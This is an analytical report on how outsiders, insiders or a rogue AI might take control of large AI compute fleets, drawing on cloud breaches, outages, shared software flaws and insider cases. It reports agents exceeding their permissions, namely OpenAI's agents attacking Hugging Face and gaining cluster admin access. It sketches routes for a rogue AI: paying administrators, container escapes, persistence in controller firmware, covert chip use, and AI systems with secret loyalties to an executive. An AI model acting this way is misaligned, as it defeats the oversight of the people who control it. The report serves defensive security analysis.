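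Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at the US State and Commerce Departments. The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, and it should not have worked for organisations. But the company had not properly updated the software that distinguishes consumer keys from organisational ones, so Exchange Online, its cloud email service, accepted both. The group could have opened essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

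Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and after this process contributed to a major cloud outage that year, the company stopped replacing them altogether. This reduced the risk of another outage but left the old key in service, so the group that stole it could use it. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft but still could not explain it nine months later, so it could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

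In 2021, the security company Wiz found a different way into customers' data, through a flaw in Cosmos DB, the main database service in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Wiz's *ChaosDB* describes how the company's researchers started from a notebook, an interactive page for running code and displaying data, and gained complete access to several thousand customers' databases. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* adds that they also obtained internal keys for managing the service.

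Microsoft introduced the notebook feature in 2019 and turned it on for every Cosmos DB database in February 2021, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Azure security flaw left thousands of cloud databases vulnerable to hackers*. Customers could therefore be exposed without having chosen to use it. BetaNews' *Microsoft Azure found to have the 'worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine'* reports that Microsoft could not change customers' main database keys itself and had to email customers asking them to do it. Until a customer changed a key, anyone who had already copied it could keep using it.

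### The flaw that might have given control of machines

Entra ID is the system that Microsoft's business customers use to manage identities. In *One Token to rule them all*, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema describes a flaw he found in it in 2025. Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to impersonate users when communicating with one another, and an old programming interface failed to validate them properly. Starting from his own test tenant, Mollema could have become a global administrator, the most powerful kind of user, in almost every tenant in the world. The Stack reports that the tokens were also exempt from customers' security policies, so customers' own precautions might have made little difference.

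A global administrator can usually obtain the right to create, change and delete a tenant's machines, so an attacker could have tried to run jobs on accelerators other customers were renting. Taking over the physical fleet might have needed further steps, and a frontier developer may protect its clusters with separate credentials. Still, of the flaws in the table, this one came closest to giving an outsider control of many customers' compute at once.

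According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on July 17. Harris (2025), in *Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants*, reports no indication that anyone exploited it. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker with a working administrator's identity can look a lot like a real administrator.

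### Why Google's fault spread and Amazon's mostly did not

Before Google Cloud carries out a customer's request, a program called Service Control checks that the request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region has its own copy of the program and its own policy store. On June 12, 2025, the program crashed in every region. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, whose online checkout was disrupted by the outage, reproduces Google's incident report.

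Google had added new code to Service Control on May 29, releasing it in stages, region by region, so that any fault would appear while it affected only a few customers. But the faulty part of the code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, so the rollout never tested it. Two weeks later, someone entered a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, instead of in stages. Each copy of the program crashed when it tried to read the blank fields.

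The engineers restored service quickly because they had built an off switch for that part of the program. They began investigating within two minutes, found the cause within ten and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. But one of the larger regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they relied on.

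Google has promised to spread such data gradually and to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through when a check breaks. This should keep customers' services running, but if it applied to checks on authorisation or quotas, an attacker might get past a check by breaking it. A provider may therefore have to choose between reliably supplying compute to customers and reliably denying it to intruders.

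The October 2025 fault at AWS mostly stayed in one region, Northern Virginia. It began in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three separate copies of a program keep the service's network address up to date by applying plans that another program produces. Running three copies was supposed to make the system more reliable, but two of them interfered with each other. One ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new plan with an old one. The other then deleted the old plan during a routine clean-up, which left the service with no address.

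Staff restored the address in under three hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had such a large backlog that it could not catch up, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it.

Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, but customers could not start new ones for hours. The management system also had to renew its hold on each physical server before it could process changes to the virtual servers there, such as a shutdown. It did not finish until 5:28 a.m., more than five and a half hours after the fault began. A dangerous job could have been hard to stop that night through AWS's normal controls.

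The effects outside Virginia came largely through identity systems. Some customers could not sign in to AWS's management console in other regions. For about an hour and a half, users of the data-warehouse service Redshift in every region could not run queries with one common type of credential, because a defect made Redshift send its user lookups to Virginia.

AWS's longer record suggests that its failures usually stay within one region. AWS lists public summaries of 18 major service failures from 2011 to 2025. All but one of the titles name a single region, and eleven name the one in the eastern United States. The list had no 2026 entries as of July 2026. The titles can omit effects elsewhere, as the October 2025 case shows, and the list covers lost service, not security breaches. But nothing in it suggests a worldwide failure like Google's. The Google Cloud status page also lists less widespread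 faults in 2026, including a cooling failure that disrupted several services in one European zone for about twelve and a half hours.

### What a provider can keep separate

Besides isolating its regions, a provider can divide a service within each region into cells, which are separate copies that each serve some of the customers. A fault or intruder then has more boundaries to cross.

Identity systems and policy data are designed to cross these boundaries because customers want one login for every region and one quota for their whole account. A provider could limit the damage by using a different signing key in each region, or a separate key for its accelerators. But customers would have more accounts to manage, and the provider would have to replace more keys, a task that has already helped cause one outage at Microsoft.

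Even a failure at one site could badly weaken one of the defenders. The Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic held only about 2% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but this equaled about 40% of the compute Anthropic used.

In the earlier model of five equal companies with isolated compartments, the yearly chance of losing 20% of the world's compute is about 0.5% if one breach in ten spreads through a company's whole fleet, and about 2.5% if half do because they go through a shared identity system. We can't tell from the cases here which figure is more realistic, because wide breaches get more attention than small ones. But the cases do give reason to doubt that isolating data centres is enough.

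### The plug is useful only once someone notices

A cloud provider can physically disconnect its machines, which is probably the best reason to expect that an outsider could not keep control of a large number of them for long. But the provider's staff would first have to notice the intruder.

The Storm-0558 intrusion went unnoticed for at least a month. The earliest access the Cyber Safety Review Board could date was on May 15, 2023, and a State Department team first saw unusual activity in its email on June 15. The next day, a custom alert the team had named "Big Yellow Taxi" went off, and the department contacted Microsoft. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had used ordinary methods, such as stolen passwords, and it invalidated the key on June 24.

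The intruders had 31 days before anyone noticed and another nine before the stolen key stopped working. A faster way to disconnect machines would not have shortened the 31 days. Shutting down the email servers would have cut off every other customer, and the key would still have worked once they were back online.

Disconnecting machines should work better against the theft of computing time than against the theft of data, but an intruder who goes unnoticed can still take a lot. Suppose a provider has a million H100e. An intruder who openly seizes all of them and loses them after ten hours gets 10 million H100e-hours. One who secretly uses 1% of them for six weeks gets about the same amount. Halving the time it takes to cut the power would greatly reduce what the first intruder gets but barely change what the second gets.

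Detecting unauthorized use of accelerators may take less than six weeks. Accelerators are expensive and customers often have to wait for them, so someone should notice unexplained use sooner than they would notice a stranger reading email. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. But an intruder who used chips between legitimate jobs, or made each job run slightly slower, could be harder to spot.

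A takeover that caused an outage would attract attention within minutes, as Google's fault did, but outages can also delay or block warnings. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because its status page was down too, and some customers lost the monitoring systems they ran on Google Cloud. During the AWS outage, a faulty account check stopped customers from opening support cases for almost three hours. Microsoft learned about Storm-0558 from a customer, and that kind of warning might not get through if an intruder could cause an outage as well as steal a key.

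### Breaking into a hardened network for $168

Recent AI models have made breaches more likely. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described tests of OpenAI's models on a cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. It followed many recommended security practices and, unlike the institute's earlier ranges, had no deliberately planted way in.

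The table gives the results from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Without human help, the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its ranges before. As of April, its best reported result was a model completing a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

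The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so ordinary users should not get the same results. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Nobody defended the network during the attacks, whereas the Storm-0558 intrusion was discovered only because a security team was watching. The simulated company was also much smaller than a hyperscaler, which may have protections that the test did not include.

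Safeguards offer less protection when a developer reduces them for its own tests, or when a thief with stolen weights tries to remove them. Open-weight models could also match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027 if they stay six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

The low cost may matter even more than the perfect score. At the median cost, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance against a well-defended provider, and the attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts would be far from independent, because a defence that stopped one copy of a model would probably stop most of the others, and thousands of attempts would alert the provider. Even so, an attacker no longer needs to pay a team of experts for weeks to find out whether a target has a weakness.

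AI attackers also leave defenders less time. Storm-0558 kept its access for nine days after the State Department saw the first sign of trouble, about 14 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. A provider would need to detect and cut off such a model within hours.

So far, AI attackers have mostly used familiar weaknesses. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of the summer's security-test incidents, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but it found that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). For now, AI probably raises the risk most for holders with poor security, many of them small.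 The institute's result suggests that good standard security may soon be inadequate too, and the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that AI progress is changing the risks for all organisations.

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws, so a provider might find the next Entra ID flaw before an attacker does. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but fixing flaws across a large cloud takes time, and an attacker may need only one that the provider has missed.

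The earlier model has five equal holders, each with a 1% yearly risk of losing its fleet. If better attack tools raised that risk to 3%, the chance that at least one holder loses its fleet in a year would rise from 4.9% to 14%. Their failures would also become less independent, because attackers could use the same AI model against all five.

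## What could an insider do with a large accelerator fleet?

An insider who steals from a company with a large fleet gets information but no chips. An administrator can misuse some of the machines until a colleague notices. A senior executive could redirect the whole fleet by giving an order, and ordinary security does little to prevent this because the people who run it work for the executive. No insider is publicly known to have taken over a large accelerator fleet, so the evidence comes mostly from thefts and smaller-scale misuse.

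### Four kinds of insider

| Insider | Access needed | What would reveal it | Control of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of designs or weights | permission to read them | unusual copying, files in outside accounts | none; the thief needs other chips |
| Administrator who diverts or sabotages machines | permission to start, stop or reconfigure jobs | unexplained load, missing jobs, changes in the logs | the machines within the administrator's permissions |
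| Senior executive | authority over the people who have access | staff who receive the order, customers who lose their machines | potentially the whole fleet |
| AI agent with staff-level permissions | the credentials it was given for its work | its logs, and sometimes its written reasoning | whatever those credentials allow |

Dividing a fleet into isolated compartments limits what an administrator can reach, if no administrator has access to all of them. It offers little protection against an executive, who can order the staff of every compartment to make the same change. But the executive has to work for the company using the compute, because the head of a firm that has leased out a data centre would have to break the lease to use it, and the customer would notice at once.

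A rogue AI could work through any of the three humans. If it can't break into a provider, it might pay or persuade an administrator to start its computing jobs, much as Karnofsky suggests it might get human allies to rent servers.

Unlike a human administrator, an AI agent can run as thousands of copies that use the same permissions at once, and the threat of prison doesn't deter them. But a company can test a model many times before trusting it and record everything it does, which no human employee would tolerate. Agents can also gain permissions, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they got administrator access to a research cluster.

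### The theft at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres and gave him access to confidential information about them. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which describes the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This allegedly evaded the software Google used to catch sensitive data leaving its network. Prosecutors also said that in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance so he appeared to be at the office while he was in China.

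The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding stole more than 2,000 pages about Google's TPU and GPU systems, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These documents could help someone build a rival machine or plan an attack on Google's, but they gave Ding no control over Google's chips. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but he would have needed his own chips to do it.

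In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

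The judge then sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

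A more careful insider could probably have taken more than Ding did. The judge called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and a former defence official told The Wire China that Ding had gone on a "marketing spree" in China. Yet he still worked at Google 19 months after his first upload, when he downloaded the files to his own computer.

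### Staff access in other hands

In July 2020 a group led by a 17-year-old phoned Twitter employees, posed as the company's IT department and got some of them to enter their passwords on a fake login page. New York's Department of Financial Services found that more than 1,000 employees had access to Twitter's internal tools for managing accounts. The group used those tools to take over the accounts of Barack Obama and other well-known people, and collected about $118,000 in bitcoin from their followers. The attackers were outsiders, but the tools let them control accounts as a dishonest employee could have, though not the servers underneath.

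The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms, who were already authorised to do some work for Anthropic, exploited a flaw to obtain a key to the company's models. They used the models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, running without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology.

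The access stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received a tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors used some of Anthropic's compute every time they queried a model, but they did not breach its core networks or take any weights. The tip came from outside the company, as did the State Department's warning to Microsoft about Storm-0558.

Microsoft's arrangements for US defence systems came closest to giving insiders control of machines. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers were not allowed direct access, so they gave instructions to "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the commands for them. Many escorts lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful.

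Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days. The Defense Department later sent the company a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit. ProPublica had found an opportunity for sabotage but no actual sabotage, so the case is weak evidence about how often insiders abuse such access. It is much better evidence that a company can involve two people in every change and still have nobody who both understands the change and can be trusted with it.

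### How to make one person's access less dangerous

Least privilege means giving each person or agent only the access their work requires, for only as long as they need it. Twitter's tools were hard to protect partly because so many people could use them. An AI research agent that needs 100 chips for an afternoon should not hold a credential that can start jobs on 10,000.

A company can require several people to approve the most dangerous changes. Suppose 100 administrators can each redirect a fleet, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of turning against the company or losing their credentials to someone who would misuse them. The chance that this happens to at least one of them in a given year is about 9.5%. If every such change requires two administrators, it would have to happen to at least two of them, and the chance falls to about 0.5%. With only 20 administrators, the chance would be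 about 0.02%.

These figures assume that administrators go bad independently of one another and that an honest one always spots a bad request. If a lone bad administrator has a 10% chance of getting an honest colleague's approval, the risk with 100 administrators rises from 0.5% to about 1.4%. Microsoft's use of escorts suggests that the chance can be much higher than 10% when the second person doesn't understand the work.

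The assumption that two approvers will err independently is especially doubtful when both are AI agents. If one copy of a model has to approve changes proposed by another, a flaw that leads one to propose something harmful may lead the other to approve it. The second approver should therefore be a human or a quite different model.

Companies can also keep cryptographic keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs requests without releasing the key. An insider with access to the device can misuse the key but can't copy it, so the misuse should end when the company withdraws access. Storm-0558 had its own copy of Microsoft's key and could keep using it until Microsoft invalidated it.

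Vetting and logging both have gaps. Background checks cover a person's past, but Ding began stealing from Google three years after it hired him. Logs help only if someone reads them and the insider can't alter them. To protect against an executive, a company would have to send copies of its logs to people the executive can't fire, such as an outside auditor.

### What RAND's security levels cover

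*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Discussions of AI developers' security often refer to this scale. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The third level (SL3) is the first to include insiders among the attackers.

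| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures against insiders | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | outsiders using common methods | insiders are not part of the threat model | not specified |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | approval by several people, an insider threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state hacking groups | a stronger programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity | 4 |
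| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | supervised access for everyone | 8 |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access a model's weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

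They were also divided over limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If hardware restricts the flow to one megabyte per second, an insider needs about 12 days to copy each terabyte, and a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Critics said that such limits would be ineffective and would badly hamper legitimate work.

The RAND scale covers only the theft of weights, which leaves a large gap for this report's question. It does not cover an administrator who starts unauthorised jobs on half a company's accelerators without stealing anything. Many of the measures against theft would also help against that administrator, but only if the company also applies them to the systems that assign jobs, and a good RAND rating does not show that it has done so.

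Companies reveal little about how secure they are. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If this one speaker's guess is right, many developers had only partial protection against their own staff. OpenAI describes its protections for partner countries in general terms, such as hardware-backed security and measures against insider threats.

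Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights. ASL-3 is the company's own standard and is narrower than RAND's SL3. Until May 2025, the only insiders it did not aim to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic then amended it to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a foreign state had recruited them.

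When an AI company rents compute, the provider's staff become insiders too. Anthropic's security standard is meant to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these have to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Someone at Anthropic disputed the post's conclusion in a reply, but the post seems right about which teams to include, since Amazon and Google own most of the chips that Anthropic uses.

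Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes much further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It says that once AI can replace a developer's researchers or dramatically speed up their work, the developer should have security at roughly SL4 and restrict what every insider can do, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that it might fall behind less careful competitors if it did.

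Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027 and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its goals, because it is building more of its own. It has also built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, to find out how much the security would reduce productivity.

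### An executive with an AI workforce

Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit. A head of state or the leader of an AI company could replace these people with AI systems that obey one person, and seize control of a country with very few human allies.

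AI systems might be loyal to one person openly or secretly. A president could openly insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without settling what they should do if an order is illegal. A chief executive whose AI systems already do most of the company's research could secretly tell them to make the next generation loyal to the executive, and that generation would do the same to its successors. Eventually governments and armies might buy AI systems that all had the same hidden loyalty.

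An executive could also keep the best models for personal use, perhaps citing security, and have them plan strategy, write propaganda or hack into military systems. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

The size of such a workforce depends on compute. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 100 million H100e by 2030, running at 40% of peak speed. They divide that computing power by estimates of the human brain's, which range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, and get between about a million and 10 billion human-equivalent workers. The same method applied to OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 gives 14,000 to 140 million. The range is too wide to be a very useful forecast, but even 14,000 workers is more than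 most conspirators could recruit.

The argument holds only if AI can outperform top human experts at things like strategy, hacking and weapons design while using the same amount of computation as a human brain. The routes that rely on loyal AI also require governments or armies to put it in important positions. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

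An AI that helped an executive in this way would be obedient rather than rogue, but the two dangers are connected. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the argument, pointed out that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI with great power and could not easily use humans to control it. If the AI was only pretending to be loyal, the executive would have made it easier for the AI to take power itself.

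### Who could stop the executive?

A company's board can dismiss a chief executive who misuses the fleet, but this only helps if the board finds out in time and the dismissal lasts. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the board could hardly remove him against his will.

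The OpenAI episode also shows how much power employees had. An executive who wants to redirect a fleet today needs engineers to change the job queues, security staff to ignore the alerts and managers to explain the missing capacity. Any of them could refuse, or tell a journalist. But refusal does not always work. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line dismissed him.

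Staff refusal is also the check that AI is most likely to weaken. In September 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, and people still led most of it. As Claude's share rises, fewer people will see an improper order or need to agree to it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train research models to refuse requests to bypass security or insert secret loyalties, and have independent groups test whether they do. Building models that disobey their owners may conflict with keeping AI under human control, but the conflict is smaller if a model may only decline to help and may not resist when people stop or retrain it. An executive with enough access could still retrain the model to comply, so Davidson and colleagues also want security that holds against senior executives.

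The law gives employees and models a reason to refuse, but it has gaps. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, an AI working as an engineer follows any legal instruction, so it inserts a secret loyalty because doing so is unethical but not illegal. Courts also mostly punish people afterwards, which does little to deter someone who expects to control the government by then.

Rival compute holders do not depend on the executive. Based on ownership at the end of 2025, Google's chief executive could redirect at most about 25% of the world's compute, and would have to take machines from paying customers to get that much. The rest would still belong to companies with strong reasons to object. This protection weakens if ownership becomes more concentrated, and Davidson and colleagues consider the danger significantly higher if only one project is developing frontier AI.

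The rivals could be weaker than their shares of compute suggest. A company whose AI greatly speeds up its own research might get far ahead, and a quarter of the world's chips running much better models could outmatch the rest. The rivals would be safer with access to models of similar quality, which is one reason Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent organisations.

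## Do the major AI clouds share the same weak points?

The major AI clouds are run separately, but they share many components, and a flaw in one of those components could expose several clouds. Most of them rely heavily on Nvidia's chips, and nearly all use the same open-source software with those chips. Google depends on Nvidia much less than the others, but its own chips still need some of that software. No publicly known attack has used a shared flaw to take over AI chips at several major clouds, but researchers have found flaws that might have helped an attacker do so.

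### The layers of an AI server

Before a model can answer a request, six layers of hardware and software have to work.

| Layer | What it does | What many providers share | What some providers do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and driver | does the arithmetic and lets other software use the chip | Nvidia's GPUs and drivers | Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium |
| Management controller and firmware | lets staff monitor and restart a server remotely | AMI's MegaRAC, OpenBMC | controllers designed in-house |
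| Operating system | runs the programs on the server | Linux | their own versions of Linux |
| Container tools | package each job and separate it from the others | containerd, Nvidia Container Toolkit | a virtual machine around each customer |
| Cluster scheduler | decides which machines run which jobs | Kubernetes, Slurm | in-house systems, such as Google's Borg |
| Model-serving software | receives requests and runs the model | vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | in-house systems |

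Even Google, which has its own chips, shares much of this software. Google Cloud's *Container-Optimized OS Release Notes* describe an operating system that Google builds for its cloud servers, which contains the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the container programs Docker and containerd, and GPU drivers. Google Cloud also lists a security flaw, publicly labelled CVE-2026-39833, that it fixed in both Nvidia's container toolkit and Kubernetes. The two programs come from different organisations but probably contain the same borrowed code.

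Two providers that both use Linux may not have the same flaws. Google Cloud warned customers about a flaw in the Linux kernel that could give an ordinary user full control of a server. It affected Google's servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, but not those running Google's own version. Google could not fix the Ubuntu servers immediately because the kernel's developers had only recently released patches, which Google still had to build into its software.

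### Three flaws that crossed company lines

In May 2025, Wiz, the security company that found the ChaosDB flaw at Microsoft, demonstrated a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which connects containers to Nvidia's GPUs and supports AI services at all the major clouds. A container is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious customer could have broken out of a container, taken full control of the server and reached the data and models of every other customer on it. The Hacker News (2025) reports Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. Cloud environments can be any size, so this figure is not a share of the world's compute.

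How far an intruder could get also depended on the provider's other barriers. The security company Upwind pointed out that some of Google's and Amazon's services run containers inside a virtual machine, so an intruder who broke out of a container would still be confined to that machine. The danger was greatest where different customers' containers shared GPUs. Wiz had already used similar flaws to reach customers' data at two smaller providers, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

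Nvidia published its security bulletin on July 15, 59 days after Wiz reported the flaw. The fix then spread quickly. Amazon had patched its own version of Linux by July 17, according to AWS's *CVE-2025-23267* (2025), which covers a second flaw fixed by the same update. EGI SVG's advisory *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) required European research computing sites to patch the toolkit, apply a workaround or remove it by July 24. There appear to be no public reports of attacks using the flaw. But anyone who found it independently during those 59 days could have used it against every provider with the toolkit.

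The same kind of flaw could help a rogue AI that starts inside a company, because developers often run AI agents in containers. An agent that could break out of one company's containers could probably do the same at another company that uses the same software. Many agents work on machines without GPUs, which wouldn't have Nvidia's toolkit, but those machines need container software too.

A flaw in a management controller could be harder to recover from. The controller is a small computer inside the server that works even when the operating system has crashed. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC controller software that let attackers bypass the login and gain full administrative access. Eclypsium names AMD, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the server makers that used the software.

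On June 25, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its list of those attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first management controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Federal agencies had until July 16, more than four months after the disclosure, to deal with it, according to the record kept by NIST, the US standards agency. Firmware fixes tend to spread slowly because each server maker has to adapt AMI's fix to its own products before customers can install it.

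The listing does not identify the victims, so it is weak evidence about the large clouds. Several large clouds design their own servers. Google, Meta and Microsoft helped found OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to AMI's software. OpenBMC reduces their dependence on AMI but could give them other shared flaws. Smaller holders of compute that buy standard servers were probably more exposed.

Eclypsium warns that an attacker might spread from one controller to thousands of servers and keep them restarting until staff intervened physically. The company sells protection against such attacks, so its worst case deserves some caution. But in 2019 it demonstrated that malicious controller software could stay on a rented server after the customer left. An owner who erased the disks and reinstalled Linux might still not have removed the intruder. This weakens one of the best arguments for denying compute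 to a rogue AI, that it loses stolen computing time when the owner reclaims the machine.

A security flaw spread through model-serving software because developers copied code from one another. The flaw could let someone with network access to a server run their own programs on it. Oligo Security found it in Meta's software in 2024, then found almost the same code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and a product from the company Modular. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

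Each project had to fix the flaw separately. Meta fixed its software in October 2024, vLLM and Nvidia in May 2025, and Modular in June. When The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings that November, SGLang's fixes were still incomplete and Microsoft had not fixed a research project with the same flaw. Oligo demonstrated attacks on two of the products but did not report that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

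SGLang's list of adopters includes xAI and the clouds of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Some of these companies may use it only for small projects or just offer it to customers, so it is hard to tell from the list how much compute was at risk. Oligo also found thousands of connections on the public internet using the messaging software involved in the flaw. Some clearly belonged to servers running models for customers, though not all were necessarily vulnerable.

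Providers that share a flaw won't necessarily fail together, because an attacker still has to get a container onto Nvidia's machines, reach the network that AMI's controllers use, or find a model server that accepts outside connections, and each provider restricts that access differently. In the earlier model, shared components would raise the correlation *r* between holders' failures but would rarely bring it close to 1.

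### One crop or several?

Geer, Bace and colleagues made the best-known argument against shared components in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), when nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. They called this a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. An attack that worked on one computer would work on most of the others, and each infected machine could attack more. They also argued that Microsoft's tight integration of its products made the software more complex, and therefore less secure, and made it harder for customers to leave. Some of Microsoft's competitors belonged to the trade association that published the paper, but the technical argument doesn't depend on which company dominates.

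The usual argument for a shared component is that it gets more scrutiny and needs only one fix. That scrutiny can reduce the expected loss and still leave a total loss more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance per year of finding a serious flaw in a component before its developers do. If half the world's compute uses one component and half uses another, and the attacker's chances are independent, the chance of losing at least half is 19% and the chance of losing everything is 1%. If all the compute uses one component and the extra scrutiny cuts the attacker's chance to 5%, the expected loss falls from 10% to 5%, but the chance of losing everything rises from 1% to 5%. To bring that back down to 1%, scrutiny would have to cut the attacker's chance to a tenth of the original 10%.

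The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is a good test of the claim about quick fixes. The security company sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time, in some cases over several days. Computers running Linux or Apple's operating system were unaffected, which supports Geer and colleagues' argument, although fewer than 1% of Windows machines crashed.

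In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested the claim about scrutiny. The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers noticed them in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem. The security company Calif later worked out how to exploit the flaws, with some help from AI.

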